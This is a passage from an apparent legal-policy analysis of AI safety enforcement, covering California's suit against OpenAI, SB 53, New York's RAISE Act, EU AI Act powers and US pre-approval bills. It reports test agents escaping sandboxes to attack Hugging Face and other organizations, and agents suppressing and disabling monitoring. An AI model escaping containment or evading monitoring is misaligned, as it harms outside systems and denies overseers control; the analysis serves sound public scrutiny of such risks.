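California is asking the court to order an end to the unlawful practices and the nuisance. It also wants the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees.

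The size of the penalty depends on what a judge counts as one violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
| A customer whom OpenAI misled | 1 million, for illustration | $2.5 billion |

A $200,000 penalty would be negligible for a company seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The penalty would be larger if the court counted every action by every agent as a separate violation, but OpenAI would argue that the whole attack was one violation. The large penalties would come from the deception claim, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. A judge has discretion over the amount and would be unlikely to go as high as $2.5 billion. Even so, OpenAI may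 face a larger penalty for what it told customers about its sandbox than for the sandbox's failure.

An injunction would affect OpenAI's testing more than the penalty would. OpenAI could easily pay the penalty for 80 losses of control and continue testing as before, but it would be in contempt of court if it ignored an order to keep cyberattack tests off the internet.

### Public nuisance and the lead paint case

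The nuisance claim is California's most direct way to address future harm. Typical public nuisances include blocked roads and polluted rivers. The government doesn't have to wait for each person to be hurt before asking a court to abate the nuisance.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint for use inside houses decades earlier. Lead damages children's brains when they swallow paint chips or dust. The governments had to show that lead paint in homes was a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and that the companies had helped create it by promoting the paint for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous.

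The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. The Court of Appeal agreed that they were liable but limited the order to houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence that their promotions had caused people to use the paint after that. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

The fund was meant to protect children from paint that was still on the walls, not to compensate children already poisoned. It could therefore pay for work in a house where no child had ever been ill, providing a remedy before any harm occurred there. But the remedy came very late for California as a whole, because doctors had been treating poisoned children for generations and the governments had plenty of evidence of what lead does.

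California's case against OpenAI has a similar structure. The agents have already attacked some computers, and Attorney General Bonta wants to protect the others. He argues that people who use the internet should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments". However, the state is relying on a few months of incidents rather than a century of medical evidence. It can make a strong case that badly contained agents break into computers, but its claim that they might cause an irreversible disaster requires much more inference.

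The case against OpenAI would also have to move faster than the lead paint litigation, which began in 2000 and ended 19 years later. Old paint stays where it is, but OpenAI will have replaced the models in the complaint many times before a case that slow ends.

### Whether California is stretching nuisance law

Critics of cases like *ConAgra* argue that governments use public nuisance to avoid the ordinary rules on dangerous products. Product liability requires proof that a particular product injured a particular person, whereas nuisance lets a government sue a whole industry over the combined effects of lawful sales, and a judge can end up making policy that a legislature never approved. Rhode Island's highest court accepted much of this argument in 2008 when it rejected a similar lead paint case. It held that the state had not identified an interference with a public right and that the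 companies no longer controlled the paint when it hurt children. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

This objection is serious for Florida, which treats ChatGPT itself as a public nuisance. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called that legal approach unusual. The objection is weaker against California, because Bonta is complaining about how OpenAI runs its own tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a research environment that OpenAI controlled. That resembles a factory whose fumes drift into neighboring streets, which is a very traditional kind of nuisance claim. OpenAI can also fix the problem itself, unlike the paint companies, which had no access to the houses.

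Whether the case involves a public right is more doubtful. In *ConAgra* the court accepted that a community has a shared interest in safe housing, and California could argue that the public has a similar interest in safe computer networks. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face has a private right to keep intruders out of its servers, and that many private rights don't add up to a public one. California's courts are probably more receptive to the state's view than Rhode Island's would be, but they have rarely had to apply nuisance law to software.

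### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, Boone reported. Pusateri added that the company has published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

Pusateri's point about other labs is fair but limited. According to Johnson, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or simply use prompts to restrain them. If this is normal practice, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were reasonable and that new rules should cover the whole industry. But a polluter can't usually defend itself by naming other polluters. Pusateri's point also helps Bonta, because it is hard to call a problem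 unforeseeable when every lab has identified it.

The improvements are a stronger defense because an injunction deals with future conduct, and a judge may refuse one if OpenAI has already fixed the problem and seems unlikely to repeat it. Bonta answers that OpenAI still can't control its agents. He cites the company's early October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The judge will need evidence about how well the new safeguards work, and OpenAI has most of it.

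### Which suit is the better test

The nonprofits' suit is a clearer test of enforcement before harm than California's. The nonprofits want a court to stop five companies mainly because of what future models might do, and if the catastrophe they fear is extinction, nobody could sue afterward. California is suing partly over harm that has already happened, so its case counts as early enforcement only if the relevant harm is a much worse loss of control, for which the Hugging Face attack was a warning.

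But the nonprofits could easily lose for reasons unrelated to timing. A judge might find that they have not lost money or property, that no law prohibits developing more capable models, or that a decision this large belongs to the legislature. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were similarly cautious about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. A dismissal on any of these grounds would leave open whether the state could stop a single dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

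The size of the freeze makes a preliminary injunction especially unlikely. Suppose the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning at trial, and a freeze until then would cost the companies $200 billion. Under the earlier formula, the judge should grant the injunction if the expected harm before trial without a freeze is more than $1.8 trillion, or 180,000 lives at $10 million each. A 1 in 44,000 chance of human extinction before trial would be enough. Anyone who takes the executives' warnings literally might think the chance is higher than that, but a judge will probably want much better evidence of the risk before halting an industry.

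California is more likely to win something. It doesn't have to prove a loss of its own, it can point to incidents that OpenAI admits, and it can ask for specific orders about isolation and monitoring. It could also argue for the presumption of public harm from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, because it is a public body suing under a statute that authorizes injunctions. The deception claim looks the safest, while the nuisance claim is riskier but would do more to prevent a future attack. A settlement in which OpenAI accepts outside checks on its testing seems at least as likely as a final judgment.

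Florida had already asked for something between the two in September 2026, when it moved in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. As a state, Florida avoids the nonprofits' difficulty with proving lost money, and it wants supervision instead of a complete freeze. But the order it seeks doesn't fit the injuries well, since most of its evidence concerns what ChatGPT told vulnerable users, not what happens when OpenAI develops a new model. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only once additional safeguards were in place, though the timing alone doesn't show that the motion caused the pause.

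## Penalties and orders for breaking a safety plan

California's case against OpenAI relies on laws much older than AI, but the state also has a statute aimed at frontier developers, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. SB 53's penalties took effect on January 1, 2026, and the attorney general can now fine a large developer for not publishing a safety plan or for not following it. The state doesn't have to show that the developer harmed anyone or that a catastrophe was close. But each developer writes its own plan, and so chooses the promises that the state enforces.

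### The four violations

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write a safety plan, publish it and comply with it. The plan must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company.

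The penalty provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four violations. A large developer is liable if it:

1. fails to publish or submit a document that the act requires, such as the plan itself or the report due with each new model
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its plan
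3. fails to report a critical safety incident
4. fails to comply with its own plan

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The list is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2024, when it accepted early action against developers that ignored their safety plans or lied about them. The legislature added incident reporting but left out early action against imminent catastrophic risks, which Anthropic had also accepted.

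SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 when a developer releases a model without running the tests it promised. The state can sue under SB 53 on the day of release, whereas SB 1047 probably would not have allowed a large penalty. The state only has to prove what the plan promised and what the developer did. Falsely claiming to have run the tests is a separate violation. A developer can defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but SB 53 has no such defense for breaking the plan.

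Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must publish a report with each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty provision applies only to large developers. The attorney general can't use it against a start-up that lies about a model, however capable the model is.

### A promise in place of a duty of care

In SB 53, the legislature uses the phrase "due care" only in its statement of intent, where it notes that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. No binding section of the act requires that care. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

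The group's further argument that a company could publish a plan amounting to "we do essentially nothing" probably goes too far. SB 53 defines a safety plan as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that such a document isn't a safety plan. But a plan with one easy test and a lenient pass mark would meet the definition. The state can check whether a plan covers the ten topics, but it can't fine a developer for covering them badly.

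A developer can also change its plan, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The act doesn't make clear which version applies in the meantime. Suppose a developer drops a promised test from its plan on March 1, releases a model on March 5 and publishes the new plan on March 30. The attorney general would argue that the published plan still applied on March 5, and the developer would reply that it had already changed the plan. The attorney general has the better argument, because a public plan would be of little use if a developer could revise it in secret.

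The duty to follow the plan is therefore more like a contractual duty than a duty in negligence. SB 53, like contract law, makes breaking a promise a wrong even if nobody is harmed. But the developer makes this promise to the public, and only the state can enforce it.

SB 53 adds to a developer's duties under other laws, so the ordinary duty of care still applies. If a model hurts someone, the victim can argue that the developer was negligent even if the developer followed its safety plan in full.

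### Near misses that a developer may not have to report

A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Imminent risk only sets a reporting deadline here, whereas under SB 1047 it determined whether the state could seek a large penalty.

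The definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

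Under this definition, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. It lost control of its agents, but they don't appear to have injured anyone. The state could try to rely on deception, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty. But it would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just found a hole in a badly built sandbox. OpenAI's later discovery that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts fits the definition better.

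Large developers must send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary might mention a near miss, but it would give the developer's own view of how serious it was.

*The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a broader definition than California's. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, without requiring injury. This suits early enforcement much better, because a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe learns most from incidents that did little damage, and California's definition excludes most of those.

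### Enforcement in 2026

The California Attorney General's office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. But SB 53 doesn't appear on the cover page of the suit the office brought against OpenAI six weeks later.

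The California Attorney General alleges in that suit that OpenAI broke its internal policies and deliberately omits or removes the safeguards on its public models while it experiments. Whether this would violate SB 53 depends on what OpenAI promised in its published plan. The plan may not include the internal policies, and removing safeguards during tests doesn't break the plan unless OpenAI promised to keep them on.

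SB 53's penalty provision authorizes only a fine, but the act leaves remedies under other laws intact. If the attorney general challenged a developer's failure to follow its safety plan as an unlawful business practice, a court could order the developer to follow the plan.

A plan could also make such an order specific enough to enforce, unlike the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD. If a developer promises in its plan that a named laboratory will run five listed tests before each release, the judge can copy those words into an injunction, and the developer would struggle to argue that its own words are unclear. But if the developer promises only "appropriate testing", the order will be as vague as the one against LabMD.

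Even a clear violation is hard to prove without the developer's records. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and given the attorney general unredacted plans on request. SB 53 lets a developer redact its plan to protect trade secrets or security. The developer has to keep the redacted passages for five years, but the attorney general would probably need a subpoena to see them.

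Employees may be the best source of evidence that a developer broke its safety plan. SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal complaints. An engineer who knows that her company skipped a promised test could give the state most of the evidence it needs before the model hurts anyone. If she saw only that the promised test was useless, she would have to persuade the state that the model itself posed a specific and substantial danger, and even then the state would have no violation of the plan to penalize.

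### How New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

New York came close to imposing a real duty of care. The legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Developers would also have needed "appropriate safeguards" and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could have sought penalties and injunctions for any violation, without showing that the risk was imminent.

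Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original duties with a version of SB 53 and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law, so New York's ban on unreasonable risk may have been in force for eight days.

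| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions for breaking the safety duties | Not in the act | Yes | Not in the act |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
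| Start date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* correctly describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but the amendments removed the duty to avoid unreasonable risk. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited the New York bill as an example of what SB 53 lacked, but that difference was gone four months later.

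The amendment also narrowed the definition of an incident. Under the original, a failure of technical controls or a model acting without a user's request counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have qualified. New York now uses California's definition, so few incidents will fall under its short reporting deadline.

At least one change was unfavorable to developers. The original act excluded some harms that another person inflicted with a model's help, unless that person's conduct was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The amendment removed this language, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The test in both states is now whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is easier to show than a "probable consequence" when a criminal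 misuses the model.

New York will also have an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements, and large developers will pay its costs. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers such things as the company's addresses, owners and contact people. This requirement differs from a license because the office doesn't decide whether the model is safe.

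### A weak plan kept and a strong plan broken

Suppose a lax developer promises in its safety plan to run one test before each release, a written biology quiz, and to withhold a model only if it answers every question correctly. Its new model scores 95%, so the developer releases it. Experts estimate that this model has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe.

A careful developer promises 90 days of testing by outside virologists. After 60 days, the virologists find that its model can help someone make a weapon. The developer removes that ability, the virologists confirm that the fix works, and the developer releases the model on day 75. Experts put the model's risk at 0.05% a year.

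The careful developer's model is four times safer, but only that developer has broken SB 53. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million from it and nothing from the lax developer. A court applying a standard of reasonable care would probably fault the lax developer instead.

The law has some ways to soften this result. A judge could set a tiny penalty because the violation was not severe, or the attorney general could decide not to sue. The careful developer could have changed its plan and published its reasons. The lax developer can't tell the public that the quiz proves its model is safe, because that would be a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk. Customers and insurers can also read its public plan and see how little the developer promises.

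There is also a case for penalizing the careful developer. The last 15 days of testing might have revealed another problem, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer judged well or was lucky. A public plan is supposed to stop a company from deciding, as a launch date approaches, that it has tested enough.

Still, the developer's lawyers will advise it to promise 30 days next time, or "testing as appropriate". Plans would then become more modest and vaguer, even if nobody's testing improved. A vague promise is also almost impossible to break, so the state would lose the clear evidence that makes plan-based duties attractive.

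British workplace law handles the problem better. An employer that doesn't follow an approved code of practice can avoid conviction by showing that it met its legal duty another way, and its general duty doesn't depend on what it promised. If AI law worked like that, the careful developer could defend itself by proving that its 75 days were enough, while the lax developer would have to show that its quiz was adequate. But this requires a general duty that applies independently of the plan, which SB 53 lacks and New York repealed.

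### Fines smaller than the cost of a test

SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine equals at most about 18 hours of a company's revenue. New York's original act covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power, and a $1 million fine would be 1% of that amount. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a model trained from scratch was at least about $10 million.

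In the earlier example, a developer saves $1 billion a year by skipping a precaution and has a 50% chance of getting caught. One violation of SB 53 would add at most $500,000 to its expected costs, or 0.05% of the saving. The state would have to prove more than 2,000 separate violations to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer. It might reach that number if a court counted each day and each model as a separate violation, but a judge would probably resist doing so.

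The fines work better for duties that are cheap to fulfill. Publishing a plan or filing an incident report costs far less than $1 million, so a developer has little reason to risk a fine. A proven violation would also embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety. But when a promised precaution costs tens of millions of dollars, the developer can choose to pay the fine instead, and the state would need an injunction to make it keep its promise.

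### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone further than either state. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, explains that the EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to identify and limit the dangers those models create. Because this duty covers the risk itself, a developer can breach it even while fully following its own plan. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty through its AI Office without waiting for an injury.

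The Commission would normally take several steps before forcing a model off the market. It can begin by requesting documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can get access to the model and evaluate it, with help from independent experts. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk the evaluation revealed. Where necessary and appropriate, it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also open a dialogue with the developer before it requires anything, and can make the developer's own commitments binding.

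Throughout, the Commission can back its demands with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the ceiling for one violation of SB 53. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $750 million, less than the $1 billion the developer saves by skipping the precaution. To deter the developer, the Commission's power to restrict sales would have to make up the difference.

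The EU's approach also treats the two developers more sensibly. The Commission could find that the lax developer's quiz was inadequate for assessing the risk of biological weapons, and require better tests. The careful developer could show the virologists' results. But officials would have to decide which tests are good enough, and Anthropic warned California in 2024 that they may get this wrong. A plan-based law avoids that danger because it doesn't require officials to judge whether the plan works.

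### Whether the EU's rules cover testing

The AI Office first used these powers over the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin reported in October, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

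Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers argued in October that they therefore fall outside the Commission's authority. The exemption exists because developers have to be able to study a dangerous model to make it safer.

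Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that agents moving through other companies' servers were plainly outside the laboratory. But "testing in real-world conditions" seems to describe trials that a developer plans, and nobody planned these incidents. The argument about risk assessment looks stronger for models that a company already sells than for experimental ones it may never release.

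If the lawyers are right, the EU's fines would not apply at the stage where the worst incidents of 2026 began, but California's much smaller fines might. SB 53 requires safety plans to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. A developer that promised to keep its test agents off the internet and then failed could owe California up to $1 million for the violation.

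## Regulator approval before training or release

Under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model without asking permission, and the state has to find a reason to intervene. Pre-approval requires the developer to get permission first. American drug companies and aircraft makers have needed such permission for decades, and several members of Congress now want similar rules for AI.

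### How pre-approval differs from a duty of care

Suppose a city requires café owners to have a permit to open a sidewalk hatch, and an inspector grants the permit after checking the barrier. An owner who opens the hatch without a permit breaks the law, even if they are careful enough to put up an excellent barrier and stand guard beside it. An owner who has a permit but forgets to put the barrier up one night is negligent, even though an inspector approved the barrier.

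Pre-approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. In a lawsuit over a breach of a duty of care, the state normally has to prove that the developer was careless. Under pre-approval, missing evidence counts against the developer, so a developer that skips its tests can't release the model, even if nobody has persuaded a judge that the model is dangerous.

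Requiring approval before release also shifts much of the burden of delay from the public to the developer. People usually keep using a released model while a court considers whether it is dangerous, so the public bears the risk. If a regulator must approve the model first, it stays off the market during the review and the developer loses the revenue. A developer that expects to earn $4 billion a year from a model would lose $2 billion during a six-month review, so it has a strong reason to produce convincing evidence quickly. People who would have benefited from the model also have to wait for it.

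SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let developers train and release models without a regulator's approval. Developers would have judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. They would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, which did not need approval, within 30 days after first releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

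### How a new drug gets approved

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The process usually takes years:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. It can start 30 days later unless the FDA stops it.
3. It gives the drug to a small group, often 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose.
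4. It tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
5. It runs larger trials, often with 300 to 3,000 patients, that usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
6. It applies for approval, and FDA staff review the trial data, the manufacturing process and the proposed label.
7. The FDA approves the drug if it is satisfied that the drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Otherwise it tells the company what is missing.

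After approval the company has to keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

Congress created the first, weaker version of this system in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

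In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back for more data, which restarted the review period each time. She was still asking for data when doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

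In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. It also required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if an official missed a deadline.

The requirement of effectiveness, though prompted by a drug that injured people, makes the safety decision much easier because regulators can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits. A cancer drug that saves lives can be worth approving despite terrible side effects, but a useless drug isn't worth even a small risk. An AI regulator would find risks and benefits harder to compare. A drug company applies to treat a particular disease, whereas people use the same AI model to write software, plan holidays and study viruses. Officials would have to weigh the danger from a few users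 against benefits spread over millions of unrelated tasks.

### How an aircraft design gets approved

A company that designs a new airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply, and the company then shows that the design meets each of them, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. The certificate covers only the design. The company also needs permission to manufacture the aircraft, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers.

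For large airliners, the FAA requires that a failure that would destroy the plane be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. They estimate this from the failure rates of individual parts and from how many parts would have to fail together, not by flying thousands of planes and counting the crashes. The developer in the earlier example, with a 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe, would have a risk of about one in 4.4 million hours, more than 200 times the airliner limit. But nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for a real AI model, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates.

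Approval also depends on what the manufacturer tells the regulator. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes involving that system killed 346 people. An AI regulator would face the same problem, since the developer knows its model best.

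### Whether approval protects the maker from lawsuits

Approval does not generally end the ordinary duty of care. In the leading drug case, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The US Supreme Court let her recover damages for an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label, because federal law allowed the manufacturer to strengthen the warning.

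Makers of generic drugs are much better protected from such claims because they must copy the brand-name label. Makers of medical devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review are also largely protected, because Congress wrote that protection into the statute. An aircraft maker can usually be liable for a defective design despite its type certificate, although a 1994 law bars most claims over small planes more than 18 years old.

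If Congress required AI developers to get a license, it would have to decide how far a licensed developer could still be sued. Shavell's model suggests keeping liability alongside approval for harm that a developer can afford to pay for. Liability matters most after release, when the developer may learn things that the regulator doesn't know. A developer whose license made it immune from lawsuits would have less reason to look for new dangers.

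### Licensing proposals in Congress

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for legislation to regulate AI. It proposed requiring licenses for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A new independent body would grant the licenses, on conditions that included testing models before release and reporting incidents.

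Two years later the senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which was much closer to compulsory testing than to licensing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

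The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) described the requirement more accurately, as one to submit information before deployment. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill mentions licensing only as something the department would have to consider when it recommended permanent rules to Congress, within 360 days. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on the same day.

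Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would immediately pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The most advanced models had reached that scale by mid-2024. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

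Some models could never get approval. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in their press release that current models have that capacity. If the sponsors are right, their bill would make it illegal to possess or release the leading models. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to make its model legal by removing them.

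Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the ban goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and possibly a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI called for "a more measured approach" in September, though by November it was one of the four nonprofits asking a California court to freeze development of more capable models.

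*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three narrower proposals that were under consideration by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the earlier proposals, none of which has become law.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who would decide | Effect on release | Status |
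|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | New independent body | License required | Outline from 2023 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Cooperation required, but no power to refuse a model | In committee since September 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations or more, plus any system with a banned trait | New Department of AI | Pause, then approval required | Introduced in September 2026 |
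| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval required | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding standards | Revised bill |

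Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Independent organizations would test the models under the MONITOR Act, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

In September, senators were also negotiating a compromise that would have combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters (2026) reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that they were debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer could still release a model without asking first, so this isn't quite pre-approval,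 but it would have to justify its precautions whenever the secretary asked, much as a British employer has to in court. This comes closer than any other federal proposal to enforcing a duty of care before harm occurs.

### Proposals abroad

China already has a form of pre-approval. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies have waited for the regulator's clearance before launching. The process mainly covers what a chatbot tells people, including about politics. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

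Some British lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The EU can restrict a dangerous model after it reaches the market, but doesn't require a license for the most capable models.

### What a regulator would need to know

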